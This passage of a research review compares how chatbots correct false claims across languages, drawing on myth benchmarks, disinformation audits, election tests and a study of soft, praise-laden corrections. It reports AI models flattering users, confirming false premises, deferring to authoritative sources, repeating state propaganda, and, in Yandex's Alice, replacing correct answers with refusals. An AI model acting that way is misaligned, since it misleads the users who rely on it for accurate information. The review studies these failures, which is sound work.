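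The drop also varied by question type. Averaged over the seven models, scores fell by 7 points on questions that TruthfulQA classes simply as misconceptions, by less than 3 on superstitions, and by almost 30 on logical falsehoods. Much of the Filipino gap therefore seems to come from tricky wording rather than from models repeating more myths.

All seven of these models have also been superseded, and GPT-5's perfect match in Filipino doesn't guarantee the same result in languages with less text. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested the later GPT-5.2 on checking claims about culture and news. With evidence to consult, it scored 97.5 in English and averaged 81.9 across ten African languages. Without evidence, the scores were 97.5 and 79.6. Few of these claims are likely to be famous myths, and the ranking of languages is odd, because Swahili was usually the strongest African language in *Uhura* but the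 weakest here with evidence, at 71.2. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that newer models have removed the gap everywhere.

### Languages with plenty of text

The most recent TruthfulQA results come from Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 100 multiple-choice questions in each of six well-resourced languages. It scored 80% in French, 79% in English, 77% in Spanish and Chinese, 76% in Japanese and 73% in Russian. Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so there may be a modest gap between languages or none. Older and smaller models' scores varied more across languages. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56% in English and 37% in Japanese.

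A model can also look equally good in two languages if a test contains only true statements. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with plain facts instead of myths. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of true statements in Korean and 80% in English. When the researchers made each statement false by replacing its subject at random, the model rejected 70% of the false statements in English but only 25% in Korean, where it was calling most statements true whatever their content.

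*Phare*, a test from the French company Giskard, is closer to a real conversation than a multiple-choice test is. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gathered misconceptions, conspiracy theories, urban legends and similar material, mainly from Wikipedia in English, French and Spanish, and turned them into false claims. They presented each claim with varying confidence, from "Could it be true that…" to "I firmly believe that…". Three language models voted on whether each of the 17 models under test had rejected the claim or expressed doubt.

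Models usually scored best in English on Phare's accuracy tests, but not consistently. Any gap on debunking is hard to interpret because the claims differ between languages. The English set has 224 items, the French 179 and the Spanish 177, and conspiracy theories make up 14% of the English items but only 8% of the French ones. The judges also counted refusals as correct, which can distort a gap. The user's confidence had a clearer effect than language, significantly changing the results of 10 of the 17 models. A confident tone lowered accuracy by up to 15%.

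Giskard updated the test in December 2025 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though developers have since released stronger ones. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), the company reports minimal differences between languages on most of its tests. Gaps remained in factual accuracy, resistance to misinformation and harmful advice, but they were narrowing with newer models. Berenstein warns that the source material for the accuracy and misinformation tests differs by language, so the gaps may partly come from the questions. Yet he also attributes the English advantage to the models' actual capabilities, and tests built this way can't establish that.

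Giskard sells testing of AI models, so it has a commercial reason to find faults, but this is less of a concern for its finding that languages differ little. The update also found that models that reason before answering were better at rejecting explicit false claims, but no better at handling leading questions or subtle false premises. If the same holds in languages with less text, the rapid progress on TruthfulQA may overstate how much answers have improved for someone who already believes the myth.

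### Health questions in two languages

Studies of consumer health questions have also mostly found small differences, but they too covered languages with a fair amount of text and used mostly neutral questions. The earliest is now mainly of historical interest. In *Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC*, Joshi, Ha and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 sixteen common questions about childhood vaccines, three times each in English and Spanish, and coders found almost no misinformation in either language.

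In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 chatbots 150 yes-or-no questions in English and Chinese, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. The chatbots answered 95.3% correctly in English and 93.8% in Chinese. The team collected the answers in May 2025, from models that have since been superseded.

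Wu and colleagues report no significant overall effect of language, but the coefficient they cite, 0.00, appears to describe only ChatGLM, the chatbot they used as the baseline, because their analysis allows the effect of language to differ between chatbots. ChatGLM scored exactly the same in both languages. The raw totals are better evidence, and they show a small gap. Scores were too high to leave much room for a large gap, as with the questions about misconceptions in VaxEval.

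Romanian is a slightly harder test. Nădășan, Păroiu and colleagues (2026), in *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, asked five chatbots 24 specific questions about autism in mid-2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, accuracy averaged 8.3 in English and 8.0 in Romanian. The difference was not significant, though five chatbots are too few to detect a small effect. The gap was wider for websites, with English sites averaging 6.9 for accuracy and Romanian ones 6.1, and the English sites also covered more of the topic. The smaller gap for chatbots might mean that they draw on knowledge from other languages when answering in Romanian, but the team collected the websites in 2019, six years before the chatbot replies, and Romanian sites may have improved since.

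## Do chatbots repeat false news more in some languages?

Several audits have found that chatbots repeat false news more often in Russian or Chinese than in English. But in one audit chatbots did better in French than in English, and another found almost no difference between English and Spanish on false claims about US elections. Most of these audits used very few claims, so the size of any gap is uncertain.

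A false news story may be only days old, unlike the old myths in TruthfulQA. The model can't have learned about a story that recent in training, so the chatbot has to search the web, where it may find the false story before anyone has debunked it.

### Seven languages in January 2025

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and keeps a database of false claims, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025). It gave each chatbot 30 prompts in each of seven languages, which produced 300 replies per language.

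| Language | Failures out of 300 | Failure rate | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 165 | 55.0% | +12.0 points |
| Chinese | 154 | 51.3% | +8.3 |
| Spanish | 144 | 48.0% | +5.0 |
| German | 130 | 43.3% | +0.3 |
| English | 129 | 43.0% | – |
| Italian | 116 | 38.7% | −4.3 |
| French | 103 | 34.3% | −8.7 |

English is in the middle of the table, although it has far more text online than any of the others.

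NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts both replies containing a false claim and non-responses as failures. The 55% failure rate for Russian therefore includes refusals as well as replies that spread falsehoods, and refusals could account for some of the gap between languages.

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, asked Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini about the 2024 European and US elections in ten languages and found major differences between languages in when the chatbots refused to answer. Microsoft seems to have added a separate filter to Copilot in May 2024 that stops it from answering election questions. A filter like this can affect one language more than another, regardless of what the model could answer without it.

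NewsGuard also sells AI companies data, including its database of false claims, for training models and building safeguards. It therefore has a commercial reason to show that chatbots fail, though less reason to exaggerate the differences between languages. Because the database is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check whether the claims were typical of false news in each language.

### How much can 300 replies show?

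Suppose first that the 300 replies in each language were independent, like 300 coin tosses. The standard error of a failure rate p based on n replies is √(p(1 − p)/n). For English, this is √(0.43 × 0.57/300), or about 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points. The margin of error for the difference between two languages is larger, about 8 points, because both rates are uncertain.

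By this standard, the Russian gap of 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The results for Chinese and French are borderline, and those for Spanish, German and Italian are not clearly different from those for English. The evidence that chatbots did better in French than in English is slightly stronger than the evidence that they did worse in Chinese.

The replies were not independent, though. The audit probably covered only ten false claims, because NewsGuard's 2026 audit also used 30 prompts, three for each claim. If nobody has debunked a story, all ten chatbots may fail on it. With 30 replies per claim, a single claim that every chatbot rejected in English but repeated in Russian would create a 10-point gap, most of the 12-point gap that NewsGuard found.

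A standard correction divides the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per claim and ρ is the correlation between replies about the same claim. If m is 30 and ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 replies carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. The margin of error on each rate then grows from 5.6 to about 11 percentage points.

How this affects the gap depends on whether the same claims were tested in every language. If the claims differed, the gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and even the Russian result could be due to chance. If they were the same, a difficult claim would raise the failure rate in both languages, so much of its effect on the gap would cancel out. Either way, adding chatbots would help much less than adding claims.

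A chatbot's answer can also change from one attempt to the next. *Stochastic lies* reports an October 2023 test that put 28 prompts about Russian disinformation to three chatbots, four times each. Accuracy could vary by more than 50% between runs of the same chatbot. Averaging over ten chatbots removes much of this variation, but a single run of one chatbot in one language may be a poor guide to how it usually behaves.

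### Pro-China claims in Mandarin and English

A more recent NewsGuard audit counts repeated falsehoods separately from refusals. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. For each claim, they wrote a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request that imitated someone trying to spread it. The main results cover only the neutral and leading questions, so each language has 20 replies per chatbot and 220 in total.

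The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of Mandarin replies and 24% of English ones. If the replies were independent, the margin of error on this 9-point gap would be about 8 points. Testing the same ten claims in both languages makes the comparison fairer, but ten is a small sample.

| Subject of the claims | English | Mandarin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan (5 claims) | 33% | 38% | 5 points |
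| The West (5 claims) | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| All ten | 24% | 33% | 9 points |

The figures are slightly inconsistent. Both subjects had the same number of prompts, so the Mandarin rate for all ten claims should be about 31.5%, and the overall gap should be 7 or 8 points.

The subject mattered more than the language. Chatbots were wrong most often when asked about Taiwan in Mandarin, but they were also wrong a third of the time when asked in English. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media dominate the sources. This would help explain why the language gap was smaller for Taiwan than for the West, since there would be few reliable reports in English either.

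The difference between English and Mandarin varied widely by chatbot. Meta AI repeated false claims in 10% of English replies and 25% of Mandarin ones, while DeepSeek did so in 30% and 50%. Mistral's Vibe and Grok each had twice the rate in Mandarin as in English. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi repeated false claims more often in English than in Mandarin. ChatGPT had the lowest rate across both languages, at 13%.

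These gaps for individual chatbots are weak evidence because each chatbot gave only 20 replies per language. Meta AI, for example, gave two false replies in English and five in Mandarin. Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin, but that is not very surprising either, because a fair coin would land heads at least eight times out of 11 about 11% of the time.

In one example, Lin and Blachez asked Vibe whether millions of Taiwanese citizens had signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. In English, Vibe answered that there was "no credible, widely reported evidence" of this. In Mandarin, it answered yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

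The audit also found stock phrases from Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", in 18% of Mandarin replies and 7% of English ones. Many of these phrases express political positions rather than debunked claims, so the gap is evidence of slant, not of a lower correction rate in Mandarin.

None of the five companies that responded disputed the figures in their published replies. Perplexity acknowledged that its behaviour can vary by language and by the model it uses. Mistral said it filters disinformation sources from its training data, blocks untrustworthy websites, and works with public institutions because reliability varies by language and region. Inflection said Pi has strong guardrails and tells users to double-check important information. Meta was reviewing the replies, and Microsoft asked questions about the audit but did not comment further. OpenAI, You.com,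 xAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did not respond.

It is not entirely clear which models the audit tested. The method section lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, the same versions as in January 2025, although much newer ones were available by July 2026. Either Lin and Blachez tested old versions or the list is out of date.

### How often do chatbots debunk false news in English?

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot pointed out the false premise. The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less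 often than ordinary search results did.

All the questions were in English, so the test can't show whether chatbots do as well in Russian or Mandarin. The result is similar to the English result in July, when 24% of replies repeated pro-China claims, but the two measures differ because a reply can fail to debunk a story without repeating it. Both tests relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks.

Google objected that many of the responses counted as failures gave users helpful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. A small experiment published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gives this some support. Its author was suspicious of a NewsGuard finding that chatbots repeated claims from the Russian Pravda network 33.55% of the time. The author asked ChatGPT and Copilot about Russia's motives in Ukraine, and both gave mainstream explanations. But an open question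 doesn't test whether a chatbot will reject a specific falsehood, so the two results are compatible.

Chatbots do less well on some obscure stories. The British think tank Demos tested them on 50 claims from a fake human rights group founded by the late leader of Russia's Wagner paramilitary force, including one that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the models rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52% of replies and served the propaganda in 16.6%. Demos collected 3,000 replies to prompts in English, German and French, according to Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*. The percentages combine all three languages. OpenAI has since retired one of the models tested, GPT-4.1 Mini.

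Timing can matter as much as the choice of chatbot. In October 2026, a video probably altered with AI accused a Texas Senate candidate of sexual misconduct. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated the allegation when NewsGuard asked about it. When AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the tools cited the fact-checks, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available at first.

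Differences in when fact-checks appear could easily produce a language gap that shrinks within days. If fact-checks of a story appear in English on Monday and in Spanish on Thursday, researchers may find a large difference on Tuesday and none on Friday. They should therefore test all the languages at the same time, and ideally repeat the test a week later.

### Russian, Ukrainian and the war

The war in Ukraine has prompted chatbot audits in Ukrainian and Russian. In *LLMs as information warriors*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) asked three chatbots 28 questions related to common Kremlin claims, such as whether Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre. They did so in October 2023 and again in May 2024, after Google had replaced Bard with Gemini. The table shows the share of answers that fully matched the team's own. Companies have since replaced all these versions, so the results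 are mainly useful for showing how gaps between languages change.

| Chatbot | English, 2023 | English, 2024 | Ukrainian, 2023 | Ukrainian, 2024 | Russian, 2023 | Russian, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, then Gemini | 64% | 75% | 96% | 61% | 56% | 25% |
| Copilot | 46% | 64% | 64% | 54% | 46% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 61% | 96% | 64% | 89% | 4% | 82% |

In 2023, Google's chatbot was 32 percentage points more accurate in Ukrainian than in English, but seven months later its Ukrainian answers were 14 points less accurate than its English ones. Perplexity initially had difficulty writing in Russian and gave almost no accurate answers in the language, but its accuracy there later rose to 82%. A gap between languages measured in one version of a chatbot may therefore disappear or reverse in the next.

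Refusals explain only part of the 50-point gap between Gemini's English and Russian scores in 2024. Gemini gave no relevant answer to 29% of the Russian questions. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, it would have scored only 54% in Russian.

Makhortykh and colleagues also checked whether chatbots that mentioned the Kremlin's version of events told the user it was false or unsupported. In 2024, Gemini did so in 75% of such replies in English, 100% in Ukrainian and 44% in Russian. These percentages measure correction more directly than the accuracy scores do, but the Russian figure appears to represent only four out of nine replies.

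Some of the accuracy questions did not involve debunked claims. One asked how many Russian soldiers had died by August 2023, and the team accepted any answer from 120,000 to 240,000, a range based on estimates by US and Ukrainian officials. A chatbot could give an answer outside that range without repeating propaganda.

In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) tested newer chatbots with seven questions in the same three languages. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright, though in 5–19% of cases they treated established facts as matters of perspective. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it endorsed Kremlin terms in two of its seven replies (29%), for instance by calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup".

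The difference was much larger for Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex. It endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian replies and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. When the researchers asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, Alice wrote a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*), so the underlying model could evidently produce the right answer.

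Under NewsGuard's 2025 definition, Alice would fail at least 86% of the time in both languages and might show no language gap, even though it gives propaganda to Russian speakers and no answer to English speakers.

Samokhodskyi calls the replacement deliberate censorship. That is plausible for a Russian company, but the project's method, described in Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, is not meant to prove intent or infer causes. Seven questions are enough to detect behaviour as extreme as Alice's, but too few to measure a modest gap in the Western chatbots.

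Language made less difference in a comparison of five western European languages by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war and counted replies that cited Russian state-linked sources. Spanish and Italian each had 12 such replies out of 60, while French and German each had 9 out of 60. The wording of the question had a clearer effect, as the share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These figures don't show how often the replies were false, because a chatbot can cite a state outlet to correct it.

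### US election claims in Spanish

News reports in September 2026 widely quoted a 16% drop in the quality of chatbots' election answers in Spanish. The figure comes from another ISD study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), and mostly concerns incomplete answers about how to vote, not repeated falsehoods. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta in June 2026. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions that contained false or misleading claims, and asked all 20 in English and Spanish.

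| Result | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete answers about voting | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate answers about voting | 12% | 18% |
| False or misleading claims refuted | 91% | 89% |
| False or misleading claims affirmed | 4 of 300 | 7 of 300 |

About 64% of the 16-percentage-point drop in the first row came from answers that were incomplete, ambiguous or hedged. Some, for example, left out a deadline or didn't mention that a voter without the right identification could cast a provisional ballot. These omissions could cause someone to lose their vote, but they are different from telling a user that a false claim is true.

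The difference on false claims was only 2 points. If the 300 replies in each language are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the results are consistent with a modest gap, but not with one as large as the gap on voting procedure. Meta's model even refuted more claims in Spanish (82%) than in English (76%).

A language model coded these replies, and analysts who checked 5% of them estimated its accuracy at 92% to 100%. If accuracy was near 92%, coding errors could hide or create a gap of a few percentage points. Such errors are less likely to explain the large gap on voting procedure, because people coded those replies using reference answers from official sources.

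The refutation rates are probably close to a best case, because most of the claims concerned well-known controversies that journalists had already checked, and each conversation lasted only one turn. On a less clear-cut question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six models failed to refute the claim in either language.

Spanish speakers also got less help in checking the answers. About 3% of English replies to the false claims had no linked sources, compared with one in six Spanish replies. In English, 81% of replies pointed users to official sources, compared with 69% in Spanish. A reply can count as a refutation even if it gives the reader no way to verify it.

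Models seem to have improved since the 2024 election. That year, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* described a test of five models on 25 questions. Asked about voter fraud in English, Gemini correctly said it was extremely rare, but when asked in Spanish, it listed ways to root it out. According to Fortune (2024), more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones.

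Factchequeado, a Spanish-language fact-checking outlet, reports in *¡Ojo! No es buena idea preguntarle sobre las elecciones de Estados Unidos* (2026) that some models, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, have improved and no longer misinform Spanish speakers about election fraud as they did in 2024. The outlet took part in the earlier test and is a partner of ISD. The two tests used different questions and models, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the gap has narrowed.

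### Are chatbots worse at news in general in some languages?

A chatbot might repeat more false news in a language because it handles all news poorly in that language. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately chatbots answer questions about news in general. Over 14 days in February 2026, they gave six models with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day reports from six BBC services. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish.

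The Hindi gap seems to come mainly from search. Models answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often had different details. The questions also differed between languages because each set came from local reporting. One Hindi question asked for the time and place of a car crash in Kanpur, which few English-language sources would mention.

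Russian was no harder than the other languages on this test, so NewsGuard's high Russian failure rate is less likely to reflect a general difficulty with Russian news. But the models in this test were about a year newer, and the BBC is an unusually reliable source. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), however, compared how eight models judged the same claims in English and other languages, and found that the gap between English and the other languages was as wide for encyclopaedic facts as for fact-checked news. Some of the gap on false news may therefore be part of a broader weakness in judging facts outside English.

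A chatbot that answers ordinary news questions well may still fail to correct a user's false claim. When Suzgun and colleagues changed details in the questions to create subtle false premises, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented facts 64% of the time.

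## Are corrections worded less plainly in some languages, and do readers notice them?

Models tend to word their disagreement with false statements less plainly in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English or German. English and German readers often miss soft corrections. The evidence for both points comes mainly from *Pushback in a Haystack*. The study included no tests of Hindi or Yoruba readers, so it is unclear whether softer wording misleads them.

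### Exam errors in five languages

The team took its false statements from MMMLU, a translated set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to law. It made each statement by completing a question with a wrong option, as in "Beijing is the capital of Japan". The 179 questions in the sample had three wrong options each, giving 537 false statements per language. Hindi speakers on the team found the published Hindi version archaic and ungrammatical, so the team used a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

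Seven models replied to these statements: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. There were three kinds of prompt. In the first, the user asked whether the statement was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam wanted search terms or resources on it, and in the third, a professor wanted academic papers on it. Some of the student and professor prompts also gave a source for the statement, such as a textbook, a friend or the professor's own research. Neither the student nor the professor asked whether the statement was true, so the model had to point out the error without being asked.

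The team then labelled four types of phrase in the replies. The examples here are translations.

| Type of phrase | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | The statement is false or needs correcting | "made a serious mistake" (Yoruba) |
| Indirect pushback | Softened or qualified disagreement, or a better alternative | "I would like to correct one small thing" (Hindi) |
| Praise | A compliment on the statement | "very profound" (Chinese) |
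| Confirmation | The statement is true, or at least partly true | "is physically correct" (German) |

Praise and confirmation have separate labels because a model can give either one without the other, as *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out. For example, a model can call a question fascinating and then reject its premise.

The labels cover only phrases that an ordinary reader would recognise as agreement or disagreement. If a reply gave the right facts but never connected them to the user's mistake, it was labelled as having no pushback. The annotators, who were not experts in medicine or physics, couldn't reliably tell when such a reply contradicted the user, and a student might not be able to either.

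### How reliable are the labels?

Two native speakers of each language checked 200 lines of replies, and Gemini 3.5 Flash then labelled the full set. The table shows agreement as kappa values. The last two columns average the model's agreement with the two speakers.

| Language | Two speakers, all labels | Model and speakers, explicit refutation | Model and speakers, indirect pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
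| English | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Agreement between annotators was highest in Yoruba, but the procedure may partly explain this. For languages other than English, both annotators started from the same suggested labels, which the lead annotator had written for an English translation of the reply. They could change these labels and sometimes did. Both German annotators, for instance, rejected the suggestion that *bildhafte* ("vivid") was praise. But people who edit the same draft tend to agree more than people who start from scratch.

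The model recognised explicit refutation much better than indirect pushback. It was worst at recognising indirect pushback in Yoruba and German, so labelling errors could explain modest differences between languages in this category. Kappa also doesn't show whether the model found too many or too few soft phrases in Yoruba.

### Softer disagreement in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba

Across all languages and models, 65.3% of replies to the students and professors pushed back in some way, including soft disagreement. Typically, fewer than half of these replies explicitly refuted the claim, which suggests that about a third of all replies, or fewer, plainly corrected the user.

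Pushback also appeared alongside praise or confirmation in 29.4% of replies, or about 45% of those that contained pushback. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its replies. Most models usually put the praise or confirmation first, so a student who stopped reading early might miss the pushback. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback.

In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most replies that pushed back did so only indirectly. Four of the seven models (both Qwens, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma) used explicit refutation less often in these three languages than in English. Five of the seven gave the most praise in Hindi. The language of the prompt therefore seems to affect how corrections are worded, but not in the same way for every model.

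Models also responded to the apparent authority of the source and the user. They pushed back less on statements from a textbook than on those from a friend, and they tended to refute students more explicitly than professors. These effects were similar across languages. Models still refuted errors less explicitly when the user wanted resources than when the user asked for a check, even when the team moved the false statement to a different part of the prompt, changed the user's grammatical gender in Hindi and German, or turned off reasoning in the open models.

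Some of the soft wording may reflect real uncertainty. If a model has less information about astronomy in Yoruba than in English, "this is rather improbable" may accurately convey its uncertainty. To separate uncertainty from politeness, researchers could look only at statements that a model flatly rejected when asked about them directly in the same language. If it still hedged more with Yoruba-speaking students than with English-speaking ones, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation.

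### Do readers notice?

To find out how readers respond, the team recruited 100 native speakers each of English, German and Chinese through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person saw one of four types of reply:

- explicit refutation without any affirmation
- indirect pushback without any affirmation
- affirmation followed by indirect pushback
- affirmation only

Participants rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each. They were not told the study was about correction. Their apparent task was to pick the three best search terms from each reply, as a student might.

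In English and German, only explicit refutation reliably moved people towards the truth. After an explicit refutation, participants rated the false statement inaccurate in 46.7% of English ratings and 43.8% of German ones, and the remaining ratings were wrong or neutral. After indirect pushback, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%.

If participants were split evenly, about 25 people per language saw each type of reply and together gave about 125 ratings. The margin of error on the difference between explicit and indirect replies is then about 12 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person gave five ratings. The 18-point difference in English is probably real, but the 15-point difference in German is less certain.

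However, the replies differed in more than directness. The team used real replies instead of writing matched versions. Explicit replies had to contain several refuting phrases, while indirect ones could contain pushback on at most two lines, so some of the advantage of explicit refutation may come from repetition. With only five replies of each type per language, one unusually clear explanation could also affect the result.

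In other ways, the experiment probably made corrections easier to notice than they are in normal use. The relevant phrases had to appear in the first fifth of the reply, and the team left out the longest replies. Participants had also just rated the statement's accuracy, which could have made them more alert to disagreement.

People do better when a reply is short and they are trying to find out whether a claim is true. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans read AI replies to factual claims and opinions. On the factual claims, where the AI was always right, participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. Across both tasks, they misread the AI's position in only 9.8% of trials. This suggests many readers in the Prolific experiment missed the correction because they were looking for search terms in a long reply.

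Hedging still made the AI less persuasive. On a 100-point scale, hedged replies moved beliefs towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 15.6 for neutral wording and 13.2 for emphatic wording. Participants did not misread hedged replies significantly more often than the others, so they probably understood the AI's position but gave it less weight. Corrections may therefore work best when they say plainly that a claim is wrong, without adding words like "undoubtedly".

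Indirect pushback can be harder to interpret than a hedged answer, because the reader has to infer the disagreement. If Nick asks what Mark thought of his presentation and Mark replies that it's hard to give a good presentation, observers usually conclude that Mark didn't like it. *Emoji can facilitate recognition of conveyed indirect meaning* cites research suggesting that this inference takes extra time, because people first consider the literal meaning and then reject it. Someone skimming 47 lines for search terms may miss the disagreement.

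### Why did Chinese readers respond differently?

The only type of reply that significantly moved Chinese speakers towards the truth was affirmation followed by indirect pushback, which did not reliably work for English or German speakers. This may be because Chinese readers are more receptive to disagreement that comes with some agreement, or are better at recognising it.

The experiment can't show this, because the participants and materials also differed. The Chinese speakers were the most educated group and could live anywhere, while the English speakers all lived in the United States. Everyone got the instructions in English. The false statements also differed by language. Chinese speakers saw ones about history and psychology, for example, while English speakers saw ones about geography, medicine and physics. With about 25 people per type of reply, a few unusual participants or one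 particularly clear reply could have changed which type did best.

The result is still a reason not to assume that the English findings apply everywhere. According to the team, studies of workplaces and schools suggest that placing criticism between compliments may be ineffective. But a rule based on such studies may not suit Chinese readers.

### Is indirectness a defect or good manners?

The team notes that its results broadly fit a distinction from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who wrote in 1959 that cultures differ in how much people put into words. People in high-context cultures leave more for the listener to infer from the situation and their relationship, while people in low-context cultures say more outright. Researchers often class India, China and Yoruba-speaking Nigeria as high-context, and Germany and the United States as low-context.

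*Choosing One's Words*, a 2025 paper on indirect speech, notes that people in high-context cultures may take indirectness as a sign of maturity and social competence. If this is right, a Hindi speaker might understand "I would like to correct one small thing" as a polite way of saying that the statement is wrong, and might find a blunt reply rude.

Some evidence suggests that readers interpret hedges differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people the openings of AI answers to hard geography questions, such as "I think it's…", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. They may have treated the Japanese hedge as a matter of style, in which case a soft Japanese correction would seem weaker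 than it is when translated into English. But the same people also relied more on confident answers in Japanese, so hedging may not explain all of the difference.

The cultural explanation has several problems, starting with the country rankings it relies on. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*, reviewed the research behind these rankings and found that most of it rested on inadequate evidence and that its findings were often contradictory. They called the rankings "flawed or, at best, very limited".

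Two studies found less tentative wording in Chinese than in English, which a general tendency towards vagueness in Chinese would not predict. Hu and Cao's *Hedging and boosting in abstracts of applied linguistics articles* (2011) compared 649 journal abstracts and found fewer hedges in Chinese-language journals than in English-language ones. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence in its answers to exam questions, it used strong expressions of certainty in 80% of Mandarin answers, 53% of German ones and 42% of English ones. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak ones such as "I think".

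The two sets of results are compatible if being sure of an answer doesn't necessarily make someone blunt about contradicting others. A Chinese speaker might state a fact firmly in an article but soften it when correcting a professor. This explanation is plausible but narrower than Hall's theory, and testing it would require examples of how Chinese speakers actually correct each other.

Praise in Hindi is even harder to explain as good manners. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites research finding that compliments were common in American English but more conditional and constrained in South and East Asian cultures. If the models were copying local norms, they should praise less in Hindi than in English, but most praised more. Models also didn't consistently write natural-sounding replies in Hindi or Yoruba, which is why the paper's experiment with readers excluded both languages. Unnatural replies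 are a doubtful guide to how native speakers politely disagree.

A soft correction is defective if it leaves readers believing the claim, whatever the local norms. Indirect corrections often fail this way in English and German, but we don't yet know whether they do in Hindi and Yoruba. To find out, native speakers could edit the same reply into a direct and an indirect version, keep everything else identical, and give each version to a different group of readers. If both groups learned that the claim was false, the softer wording would do no harm and might be more pleasant to read.

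Such a test should also include popular myths. Most people have never heard the wrong answers in an astronomy exam, so they have little reason to defend them. In the experiment by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, AI replies had less effect on people who began with stronger beliefs. A parent who is sure that antibiotics cure flu may therefore be harder to convince than a student who is wrong about sunspots. Telling the parent the right answer may not be enough. *Debunking myths in medical education* argues that learners need to examine their mistaken idea and compare it with the correct explanation. With a plain correction, readers at least know which idea to examine.

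### Making the model wait

The team also tried to get more pushback by starting a model's reply to a student or professor with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue from there. They reasoned that people often say "wait" when they notice a mistake, so the natural continuation is to look for one.

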